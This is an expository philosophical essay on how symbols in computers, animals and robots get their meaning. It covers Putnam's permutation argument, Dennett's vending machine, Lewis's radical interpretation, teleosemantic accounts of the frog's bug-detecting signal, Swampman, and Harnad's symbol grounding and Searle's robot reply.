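Harnad excludes the wall by considering how a system's symbols can be interpreted, not how its mechanism works. Suppose a system has two symbols, "0", meaning "Life is like a bagel", and "1", meaning "Life is not like a bagel". The system makes just as much sense if the two meanings are swapped. Harnad calls such a system trivial because it has countless interchangeable readings. In arithmetic, by contrast, if "2" stood for three and everything else kept its meaning, "2 + 2 = 4" would mean that three and three make four. Similarly, if the English words "red" and "green" exchanged meanings, many true remarks about tomatoes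 and grass would become false. Harnad thought that a wall carries out only a trivial computation, and he suspected that the difference between trivial and nontrivial systems is all-or-none, though he admitted that nobody had yet worked it out formally.

He allowed for a few exceptions in logic, one of which occurs in ordinary electronics. Suppose a device gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the device computes "and". If low voltage means "true", the output is true whenever either input is true, so the device computes "or". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions a device of this kind, whose function depends on what uses its output. The device passes Chalmers's test under both readings, since each covers every combination of inputs. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argues that the available theories of implementation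 allow the same thing to happen with complex automata.

Even addition has a second reading. In the notation with "0", "s" and "+", if "s" means "two more than" and the other symbols keep their usual meanings, the numeral "ss0" stands for four, and "ss0 + ss0 = ssss0" means that four and four make eight. Every other correct sum also stays true, because doubling two numbers doubles their total. The reading can be extended to multiplication if "×" means "half the product of". The usual meaning of "×" wouldn't work, since two times three is six but four times six isn't twelve. Cummins asked only that a suitable interpretation exist, so on his account an adding machine's "4" would represent four on one interpretation and eight on another.

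### Reinterpreting every word at once

Harnad noticed that a swap in English could work if the meaning of every other symbol changed to compensate. Putnam had shown in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that such a compensating change is always available, though Harnad seems to have thought it a remote possibility.

Consider a language with three names, "Apple", "Lemon" and "Spoon", for three objects on a table, and two predicates, "is a fruit" and "is yellow". The apple is red and the spoon is silver. Now shift every name along by one object and shift the predicates in the same way:

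| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | the apple | the lemon |
| "Lemon" | the lemon | the spoon |
| "Spoon" | the spoon | the apple |
| "is a fruit" | true of the apple and the lemon | true of the lemon and the spoon |
| "is yellow" | true of the lemon | true of the spoon |

"Lemon is yellow" is true on the usual reading. On the shifted reading, "Lemon" names the spoon and "is yellow" is true of the spoon, so the sentence is still true. "Apple is yellow" and "Spoon is a fruit" are false on both readings. General sentences also keep their truth values. "Everything that is yellow is a fruit" remains true because "is a fruit" now applies to the spoon.

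The reason is simple. Let π be any rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, leaving none out. If a name used to refer to d, let it refer to π(d). If a predicate used to be true of the objects in a set S, let it be true of the objects that π assigns to them, π(S). Then

d is in S if and only if π(d) is in π(S).

So each simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "all" and "some". Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, which gives five rivals to the usual reading. Ten objects give more than three and a half million. Putnam strengthened the result by choosing the rearrangement separately for each possible situation. The sentences then keep their truth values in every possible situation, so knowing when each sentence would be true doesn't settle what its words refer to.

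Harnad expected nontrivial systems to show both rigidity and uniqueness. They do show rigidity, since changing the meaning of one English word causes trouble, while changing the meanings of both bagel symbols together doesn't. But the argument rules out uniqueness. This is a problem for Harnad's definition of a nontrivial system, though it fits his wider view that a reading alone never gives symbols their meaning.

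The obvious response is that "lemon" refers to lemons because people see them, pick them up and use the word for them. Putnam replied that a statement such as "words refer to what causes people to use them" is just more theory, whose own words, including "causes", can be reinterpreted along with the rest. The philosopher David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that, under the proposal, the causal connection itself settles what a word refers to, whether or not anyone has a sentence about it. Lewis was right about the proposal, but its defenders still have to explain which of a word's many causes the word refers to.

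### A war or a game of chess

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended the idea that thinking is computation, had raised the same difficulty for programs in *Tom Swift and his procedural grandmother* (1978). He was criticizing procedural semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning by the procedure a computer carries out when it receives the sentence. Fodor objected that this leaves out the relation between language and the world. He pointed out that the same program could serve as the simulation of a war or as a game of chess.

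Imagine a program that keeps a grid of 64 cells, some of which contain numbers. The number 6 can move one cell at a time, and the run ends when a 6 is under attack and has no way out. In one office, people use the program to play chess, and the 6 is a king. In another, officers use it to rehearse a campaign, and the 6 is a headquarters that the enemy has surrounded. Both machines go through the same steps, and the two would also have responded identically to any other input. They meet all of Chalmers's conditions for running the same program, but the program doesn't determine whether the 6 is a king or a headquarters.

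*The mind as a computational system* (2017) answers Fodor with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in the ways people can use it. On this view, "Boise is a city" is also meaningless when cut off from the rest of English, and it seems meaningful only because English speakers can't help supplying the rest. Even if this is right, it doesn't distinguish the two offices, because the 6 has the same connections to everything else inside both machines. The players and the officers use the 6 differently, but a meaning that depends on their use is derived meaning.

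If the simulation included enough detail, such as weather, supply lines and deserters, nobody would mistake it for chess. That would rule out one natural rival interpretation, but by the permutation argument, unnatural ones would remain.

Interpretability is therefore not enough for meaning, for two reasons. First, readings can be too easy to find, as they are with the wall, and Chalmers's conditions largely fix that. Second, even a reading that was hard to find and fits a real mechanism in every detail may not be the only one. Stricter conditions on the mechanism can't fix this, because the machines in the two offices are exactly alike. If anything besides their users makes the 6 a king in one and a headquarters in the other, it has to be outside the program, such as what each machine is connected to or what it is for.

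## A coin machine, a frog and meaning without experience

Daniel Dennett thought that only use and purpose determine what a state means, in people as well as in machines. In 1985, during a discussion with Fodor and others about how a state can misrepresent something, he suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor answered at once that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived meaning. Dennett had assumed that Fodor agreed with him. In 1987 he published an argument against both Fodor and Searle, built around the vending machine.

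### The machine that moved to Panama

Dennett's machine sells soft drinks for US quarters. It tests each coin's weight, thickness, diameter and metal, and when a quarter passes, it enters a state he labels Q. We would naturally say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Some worthless discs also put the machine into Q, and we would call those cases mistakes. But the machine responds to discs and quarters by the same physical laws, and nothing in the mechanism marks one response as a success and the other as an error. Q means "quarter" rather than "quarter or disc of the right size" only because the people who built and own the machine want it to collect quarters.

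Suppose the machine now goes to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine can't distinguish the two coins. Either coin puts it into the same physical state as before, but its new owners want quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake.

It is hard to say when the meaning changed. Dennett imagines that the machine has a counter, which read 1,435,792 when the machine left the United States and which nobody reset. He thinks neither the counter nor anything else inside the machine determines when the change happened. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and the state gets a new meaning only when somebody sees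 that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

Sometimes there will be no answer to what a state means. Panamanians use quarters and quarter-balboas interchangeably, so a real owner might never have considered which coin the machine was for. Nothing would then settle whether the machine's state means "quarter-balboa" or "quarter or quarter-balboa".

Few philosophers would dispute this about a vending machine, but Dennett held that it is also true of people. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which is always methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it "glug" too. Both gases are hydrocarbons, the tribe know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours "methane" over "hydrocarbon gas" as the meaning of "glug". Dennett concludes that there is no fact about whether they were mistaken. His opponents think there is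 such a fact, even if nobody could discover it.

His main argument for treating people like the machine is a story about a robot. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, they build a robot that can find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots. If artefacts have only derived meaning, then so do the robot's plans, however clever they are. But on the view of evolution popularised by the biologist Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built for our genes. If the robot's meaning is derived because someone built the robot to protect something else, then ours seems to be derived too.

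Unlike the robot's builder, who had thoughts about energy and danger, natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett accepts this, and says that his talk of what "Mother Nature" had in mind is a metaphor. He counts the difference as an advantage, because an explanation of where meaning comes from has to end with something that doesn't already have any. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest because the other chicks would compete for its foster parents' attention, though it surely doesn't know that this is the reason. Since there is no statement of evolution's purposes to consult, Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports two accounts of a function equally well, there is no fact about which is right.

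The word "derived" makes this argument look stronger than it is. Natural selection doesn't read anything, so a function that comes from it doesn't depend on an outside reader the way a book's meaning does. A meaning based on that function would therefore be intrinsic in the ordinary sense. The argument is stronger against the idea that our meanings are always precise and that we are the final authority on them.

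### What an interpreter has to get right

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a state's content depends on the best interpretation of the whole system, and that an interpretation must meet strict conditions to be the best. So even if nothing deeper than use and purpose settles what a state means, they deny that anyone can interpret anything as they please.

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked out the idea by asking how someone could come to understand a speaker from scratch, which he called radical interpretation. Suppose a woman whose language you don't know looks out of the window and says "Plovi". If she believes that it is raining, the word probably means that it is raining, but if she believes that the sun is out, it probably means that instead. You need to know what she believes to find out what she means, and you need to know what she means to find out much of what she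 believes. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) therefore rules out detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs as evidence and requires the interpreter to work out beliefs and meanings together. The principle of charity makes this possible. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. If it is raining, she probably believes that it is, so the interpreter can guess that "Plovi" means that it is raining and test the guess on other days and in longer sentences.

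Lewis (1974) gave the problem a more general form in *Radical Interpretation*. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past and what he would do in other circumstances, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's can also use what happens inside Karl. So on Lewis's version, two systems that behave alike can differ in what they believe.

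Lewis listed six constraints on a solution. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis put this in terms of decision theory, in which a rational person does whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. We might try an interpretation on which getting soaked has a value of −10 for him, carrying the umbrella has a value of −2, and he believes to degree *p* that it will rain. Then

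value of leaving the umbrella at home = −10*p*
value of taking it = −2

Taking the umbrella is the better choice if *p* is more than 0.2. An interpretation that assigns Karl these desires therefore can't also assign him the belief that there is only a one-in-ten chance of rain. It must still work when the forecast changes, or when he has to carry a heavy box as well.

Rationality isn't enough, though, because it would also make sense for Karl to take the umbrella if he longed to be soaked and thought that umbrellas cause rain. Charity excludes this interpretation. Karl has had much the same evidence about umbrellas as the rest of us, so he should have formed much the same beliefs. Lewis's more careful version of the principle requires some common way of learning from evidence that would lead us to roughly our beliefs, given our lives, and Karl to roughly his, given his own. This allows for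 mistakes. If Karl heard only a wrong forecast, the charitable interpretation is that he believes it.

The other four constraints connect Karl's attitudes with his language. He and the people he talks to should generally try to speak the truth and expect one another to do so. A finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. What he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes. His beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

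An interpretation of Karl has to fit the evidence that reaches him, what he does about it and what he would have done with different evidence. This is far more demanding than the key that turned a wall into a word processor, which had to fit only what the wall happened to do. If we interpreted the wall as wanting to stand still and believing that it is doing so, no evidence that reached it would change the interpretation. The program that can be read as chess or as war is a harder case. Only key presses reach it, and they are the same in both offices, so we can't tell from its evidence whether a symbol means a king or a headquarters.

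Lewis granted that the constraints leave some choice. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what the separate words mean, and Putnam's rearrangements of names and predicates rely on this. When no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, several compromises may be equally good. But Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could fit perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and no example could refute it. The philosopher W. V. Quine held the opposite view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes as the claim that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

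### Who interprets the interpreter?

One objection to interpretationism is that an interpreter's thoughts must have meaning too. If Karl's belief is about rain because somebody interprets him that way, then the interpreter's thought must be about Karl and rain. That thought would require a second interpreter, whose thoughts would require a third, and the explanation would never end.

Lewis replies that no interpreter is needed. He describes a "mighty knower", who works out Karl's beliefs from the physical facts, only to dramatise the question of how one set of facts determines the other. Karl's beliefs depend on which interpretation would best meet the constraints, whether or not anyone works it out, just as a jigsaw puzzle has a solution even if it stays in its box. Harnad had said much the same of symbol systems.

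This stops the regress but leaves open who decides what is best. Lewis says that Karl should believe what, in our opinion, he ought to believe. To the complaint that this is only our opinion, he replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is sensible advice for someone trying to understand Karl, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of what it is to have a belief, since it makes Karl's beliefs depend partly on ours. An interpretationist who wants to explain beliefs in general has to state the standard without mentioning anyone's beliefs, perhaps as a rule for responding to evidence, and then defend that rule against alternatives.

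Dennett's version has met a related criticism. He describes taking an "intentional stance" towards a system, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Jonathan Bennett, critics have attacked, often intemperately, Dennett's suggestion that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not. But we can't choose whether the predictions come true. If we can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as though it wants to protect its queen, that is a fact about the computer.

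None of the constraints mentions experience, so a being that felt nothing but fitted them as well as Karl does would have beliefs in the same sense as Karl. Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems, too, in terms of beliefs and desires.

### What the frog's eye detects

Roughly speaking, many philosophers who defend teleosemantics agree with Dennett about natural selection but doubt that interpretation can be the source of meaning. Their favourite example comes from an experiment on frogs.

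In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, such as a dangled piece of meat. To find out what passes from the eye to the brain, they recorded from fibres in the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of an aluminium dome. They attached magnets to small objects and moved them around the dome's inner surface with a larger magnet outside.

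Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth responds to small dark objects, but not to the straight edge of a large object or to a change in lighting. These fibres didn't respond when the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog's eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object and the photograph moved together. The team was tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

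The frogs lay still on a cork platform, so the recordings show what excites these fibres but not which signals make a frog strike. Philosophers usually simplify the case by supposing that small, dark, moving things produce a single signal in the frog, which makes it shoot out its tongue.

Suppose someone tosses lead pellets at the frog and it swallows them. If the signal means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or pellet or piece of meat" and so on, and the frog can never be wrong. Semantic content is what makes a state accurate or inaccurate, so a theory that allows no inaccurate states leaves content out.

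### Error from function

Teleosemantics explains error through biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we have hearts because the pumping, not the noise, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. So the heart's function is to pump, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Similarly, an inner state whose function is to occur when there is food can fail by occurring when there isn't any. Learning can also provide functions, because it too preserves responses that had good effects. Some philosophers have applied the theory to trained language models. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the approach began in the mid-1980s with the work of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau.

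Dretske, who doubted that computers handle numerical information in the true sense, took a similar approach in 1986. He started from the idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but saw a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains with his example. Some ocean bacteria can't live in oxygen and contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud that has little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate safe mud, they have misrepresented the surroundings, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Natural selection seems to support both descriptions, since the magnets indicated mud by indicating the field.

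Dretske's solution was to require learning. He argued that if an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state can't represent any fixed list of signs, so it must represent the thing itself. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. The requirement also seems to rule out definite content in any state an animal is born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

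Millikan and Karen Neander each offer a solution that doesn't require learning, but they disagree about the frog. Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the signal. Striking with the tongue helped ancestral frogs by feeding them, which it did only when something nutritious was in front of them. So the signal means "frog food here now". A signal can have this kind of content without being reliable. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to send other beavers diving for cover. The slap means "danger" even if there are many false alarms, because diving helped ancestral beavers when there really was danger.

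Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. Size, darkness and movement can affect a frog's visual system, but nutritional value can't. Natural selection could not have favoured a sensitivity to food value that no frog ever had, so on Neander's account the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". Her account also allows for error, though in different cases. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which isn't small.

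Other philosophers have given different answers. Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga favour something like "fly", because the natural kind explains why small dark moving things in a pond so often turn out to be nutritious. Nicholas Agar combines the properties. The answers differ over which strikes are mistakes, as we can see if a frog snaps at a lead pellet and then at an edible beetle, both of them small, dark and moving:

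| What the signal means | Who favours it | Lead pellet | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Mistake | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| Fly | Martínez, Artiga | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Agar | Mistake | Correct |

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory has three requirements. The system must produce some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions. Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must explain why it does so. And the system must achieve the outcome using inner parts that carry information about the surroundings or share their structure. Because Shea, like Millikan, puts much weight on what behaviour achieves, his theory seems closer to "food" than to "small, dark, moving thing".

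Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are imaginary creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that red things produce. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state means "red", which is easier to believe.

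But Neander's theory has an awkward implication too, which is that a frog with a stomach full of lead pellets has seen everything correctly. Neander would say that the frog's vision worked normally and its behaviour failed. This fits how scientists study vision, on the principle that a visual system has to represent an object's surface features before anything deeper. The content Millikan assigns to the frog's signal is more useful for explaining why striking keeps frogs alive. Both explanations seem good, and it isn't obvious that the signal must have only one content.

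Fodor thought this kind of choice was fatal. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together in the pond, evolution favours catching one exactly as much as the other, and a content that depends on how we choose to describe the frog is not a natural fact about it. Millikan and Neander each have a theory that specifies which property counts, but their answers differ. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper by Artiga, lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports an apparent consensus that none of them is convincing. Dennett doesn't see this as a problem, because he never expected a precise answer.

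The disagreement about the frog's signal is narrow, because function rules out nearly all the rival meanings and leaves only a few. In Putnam's argument, by contrast, any object in the world could be a rival meaning for "lemon". Nobody in the debate about frogs thinks the signal could mean "spoon" or "seven", because spoons and the number seven had no part in feeding frogs.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object, more basically, that function gives an animal only a poor sort of relation to the world, not real content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection assumes two tests for content. Content must be able to be true or false, and it must distinguish between different ways of picking out the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. They argue that the objection works only if teleosemantics has to pass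 both tests. The long argument over flies and food suggests that the second test is much harder for a frog to pass than the first.

According to an earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, these theories usually concern the simplest kind of aboutness, on which understanding is supposed to build, rather than how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them. Someone can therefore say that the frog's signal means "food" without claiming that the frog understands or feels anything.

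### A man with no past

In 1987 Davidson described a case that became the best-known objection to teleosemantics. By pure chance, some particles collide and form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman, who walks and talks just as Davidson would. Swampman has no evolutionary history and no childhood, so neither evolution nor learning has selected any part of him for anything, and his parts lack the functions that teleosemantics requires. On the standard versions of the theory, his brain states aren't about anything, and when he says "It's raining" he has no belief that could be true or false.

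Davidson accepted a similar conclusion, since he also thought that content depends on a history of contact with the world, though not on natural selection. Lewis's constraints give a less clear result. Davidson's beliefs and desires would explain Swampman's behaviour as well as they explain Davidson's, which favours attributing them to Swampman. But under the principle of charity, Swampman should be given the beliefs that his evidence supports, and in his first minute he has had almost no evidence. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that the original problem was too individualistic, because Karl isn't the only one of his kind. It isn't clear whether Swampman belongs to Davidson's kind or is the only one of his own.

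Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is wrong. Water is H₂O, so there couldn't be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to suppose there could. Likewise, if thoughts are states with a certain kind of history, Swampman only seems to have them. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has evolved, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. Papineau allows that Swampman may well have thoughts, but holds that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if thoughts without functions are possible, the theory hasn't reduced thoughts to functions. A third option is to define function without history. Bence Nanay, for example, counts something as a trait's function if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness.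 Critics have attacked that definition heavily.

Swampman is a harder case when we ask what he experiences. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at any moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has whatever experience Davidson would have had. When he faces a ripe tomato, it seems to him that something red is in front of him, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided the problem by holding that experience depends on history too, so Swampman might feel nothing. Neander and Papineau prefer to say that he has experience but that it isn't about anything. On their view, someone could feel everything a person feels and mean nothing by it, which is the reverse of Harnad's worry about systems that feel nothing.

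Like Swampman, a newly built robot has no past of its own, although it does have designers. Dretske told Dennett that we might build an artefact that came to have original intentionality, but that it couldn't have any at the moment we finished building it. Its engineers would only have assigned functions to its states, as with the coin machine, and the robot would have to learn from its surroundings before those states could have any meaning of their own.

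## A robot that names what it sees

Harnad had already described the kind of learning such a robot would need in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary must first learn what a few words mean some other way. Harnad proposed that these first words name things the learner can already pick out with the senses. Fodor and others had said that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this skipped most of what needed explaining, because a machine that could find the things its symbols refer to would already do much of what minds do.

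### Horses, stripes and zebras

A person who looks at two horses can judge how alike they are, and can also recognise each as a horse and not a mule or a giraffe. Harnad thought that these abilities need different inner states.

A person needs only *iconic representations* to compare the horses. These are inner copies that keep the shape of whatever reaches the senses, such as the outline a horse casts on the retina. Laying one copy over another shows how much they differ, and this doesn't require an observer inside the head. We can therefore compare animals without knowing what they are.

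Copies are not enough for recognition, because a horse casts a new shape every time it turns its head, and the shapes of horses shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys. Recognition takes a *categorical representation*, a copy filtered to keep only the features that separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. Which features work depends on the alternatives. Neck length is enough to tell horses from giraffes, but not from donkeys. Some filters may be inborn, and Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, guessed that our stripe detector largely is. But evolution couldn't have prepared us for every category we use, so we must learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them from the copies if its naming were corrected, though he said that any other mechanism that could do this would serve as well.

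The machine can now produce the name "horse" whenever a horse is in front of it. Harnad denied that the name yet means "This is a horse", because the machine can't use "this" or "is" in any other sentence. It has a set of labels and nothing to do with them. The labels become symbols when the machine can combine them into descriptions of further categories:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could use this description to identify the first one they met. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from the two words that define it. Harnad thought that the rest of a language could be built up in the same way, including words for things that nobody could observe. His example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse whose horn disappears whenever anyone looks at it or tries to measure it. No such animal has ever caused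 anyone to use the term, but we understand the term if we understand "horse", "horn" and the other words in the description.

Harnad and two colleagues, Cangelosi and Greco, tried out this inheritance on a small neural network in 2000. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi describe the network in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). It had 49 input units that served as a retina and six that received words. It learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles of various sizes, and then to name them. Finally it learned new words only from their combination with old ones, as in "square is symmetric" and "rectangle is asymmetric". The team called learning from the pictures "sensorimotor toil" and learning from the words "symbolic theft", because the network could acquire a category from words without having to find its features. The experiment illustrates how a word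 could inherit a connection from other words, but with only four shapes and a few words, it provides little evidence about whether a whole language could.

### The pen pal and the robot

The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its written conversation from a person's. In a demanding version of this test, which Harnad calls T2, the machine must be able to exchange letters for a lifetime and remain indistinguishable from a human pen pal. T3 also requires it to do everything a person can do with body and senses. A T3 robot could write about kettles, and it could also find one in a strange kitchen, fill it and put it down quickly if the handle was hot. A program that only manipulates symbols could in principle pass T2, because letters are symbols, but it could not pass T3, which requires sensors and motors.

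Imagine a T3 robot that produces the inner symbol CAT when there is a cat on the stairs, and steps over the cat. It would keep doing this even if everyone who could read its symbols disappeared, whereas a book about cats would then be only ink on paper. Harnad therefore holds that the connection between the robot's symbols and the world doesn't depend on a reader. He admits that "CAT means cat" is still an interpretation, but it has to fit what the robot does with cats as well as how CAT combines with other symbols, and nobody outside the robot makes its behaviour fit.

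Nothing in the program that the two offices use for chess and for war determines whether the number 6 stands for a king or a headquarters. If we gave one of the machines a camera and an arm, and it used the 6 to find and move a wooden king, the 6 would be connected to that piece through the camera and arm, and not only through the machine's users.

Two critics of Harnad, Christiansen and Chater, took the symbol grounding problem to be that outsiders can reinterpret a system's symbols as they like. Harnad replied that the problem would remain even if someone proved that a system had exactly one interpretation, because that interpretation would still come from outside. He did not offer T3 as a guarantee of a single reading, so it is no objection to T3 that rival readings survive it, as some surely do. If a robot sorts lemons from spoons, it is very awkward to read its "lemon" as a word for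 spoons. But its behaviour may not settle whether "horse" means horses or things that look like horses, so the dispute over the frog's signal could arise again for the robot.

Harnad avoids that quarrel by expecting less from a theory of error. He imagines a world that contains only edible mushrooms and slightly poisonous ones that look very similar. A forager who eats a poisonous one feels sick, and one who refuses an edible one goes hungry. Both kinds of mistake train the inner filter. If the forager moves to a new wood where the old features mislead, the filter has to change. Harnad says the issue is which mushrooms the forager learns to eat and avoid, not what they "really" are. That may be all psychology needs, but philosophers who want to know exactly what the forager's word is true of will find it evasive.

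### The plane that doesn't fly

A grounded system does more than compute. A program can run on silicon or on water pipes, but a T3 robot needs sensors that turn light, pressure and sound into inner signals. Engineers call this process transduction, and not every material can do it. The robot's symbols also depend on more than rules about their own shapes. If we swapped the filter for horses with one for kettles, "horse" would keep its place in every rule but would no longer pick out horses.

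A computer can simulate sensors too, and Harnad accepts that it can simulate any physical system as closely as we like. But a simulated plane doesn't fly, and a simulated furnace produces no heat. Things that fly are alike because they obey the same equations of motion, not because they run the same program. Similarly, a simulated robot in a simulated world neither moves nor sees, and Harnad concludes that it doesn't think either. Plugging a camera into the computer that runs the simulation would no more build the robot than it would build the plane.

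Calculation differs from flying, because a simulated pocket calculator that shows "4" for "2+2=" gives as good an answer as a real one. This follows from Harnad's own definition, on which a computation remains the same in any material. The plane example therefore has the same problem as Searle's simulated rainstorm. Whether a simulated thinker thinks depends on whether thinking is more like calculating or more like flying, which is the question the example was meant to help answer. People who believe that thinking is computation will say it is more like calculating.

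Harnad has a separate reason for grouping thinking with flying. He argues that the calculator's "4" is about a number only because someone can read it that way, whereas a person's thought that the cat is on the mat is about the cat whether or not anyone reads it. His argument depends on that contrast, which an interpretationist would reject. Harnad also explains why it is tempting to mistake simulated thinking for real thinking. Anyone can see that a simulated plane has stayed on the ground, but only the thinker can observe thinking, so the simulation's failure goes unnoticed. This is a fair explanation if he is right, but it also means that nobody has observed the failure.

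The simulated robot is a harder case for Harnad than the simulated plane. Its word "cat" is linked to simulated cats, which are patterns in a computer's memory, and Harnad can say that these count as cats only because someone interprets them that way. But the link between the word and the pattern is causal and holds whether or not anyone interprets it. If such links ground a word, perhaps the simulated robot's word is grounded, though in a piece of computer memory rather than in a cat. To resist this, Harnad has to treat the pattern as one more symbol. But the pattern is also a physical state of a machine, and it isn't obvious why a robot's words couldn't be about such states.

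### The man behind the camera

Before Searle published the Chinese room argument, researchers at Yale suggested to him that although Schank's program might not understand its stories, a computer would if it controlled a robot that could see, walk, hammer nails and eat. Searle noted that this gives up the claim that thinking is only a matter of symbols and rules. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some that he hands out make the robot's arms and legs move, but he doesn't know this. When a hamburger appears in front of the camera, he receives more symbols, looks them up and hands out others, and the robot picks up the hamburger. He understands no more than before, and he concludes that the robot has no thoughts about hamburgers or anything else.

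Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, argued that models which use more than symbols are immune to the Chinese room argument. In the original room, Searle's testimony counted because he did everything the computer did. In the robot he doesn't, because the camera turns light into symbols before they reach him. This transduction isn't symbol manipulation, so he can't take it over by following rules. If he looked at the hamburger himself instead, he would see it, so he couldn't claim to do everything the robot does without seeing.

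The man in the robot can therefore report only on one part of it, and his ignorance is little evidence about the whole. This is the systems reply, which Harnad rejected for the room but accepts for the robot. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) found this mysterious, because if the man has no way to get from symbols to meanings, neither does the room or the robot. He called the appeal to transduction ad hoc, saying that Harnad had picked it to block the argument and not because of anything known about how brains produce thought. He also considered behaviour irrelevant, since an electric engine and a petrol engine can deliver the same power by quite different internal processes.

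Harnad responded that much of the nervous system is devoted to sensing, moving and the inner copies that go with them, and that no robot could pass T3 without transduction. These are reasons to include transduction apart from the Chinese room, but they show only that a machine needs it to do what people do, not that it helps make the machine's symbols mean anything to the machine. A camera on a tripod also turns light into signals, and it is no closer to understanding hamburgers than a calculator is. Immunity to Searle's argument removes an objection to the robot but isn't evidence that it understands. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues similarly argue in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) that a body with sensors isn't enough for a robot driven by a language model to understand.

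Searle also argued that if "grounding" is another word for content, we don't need it, and if it isn't, it has nothing to do with the mind. The second part doesn't follow, because a connection to hamburgers might be one of several things that a thought about hamburgers requires. Harnad himself raised a more troubling doubt. He asked whether the robot's symbols might have only borrowed meaning, better supported than a book's but still not the robot's own, and said that neither logic nor experiment could decide.

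### Robots that invented their own words

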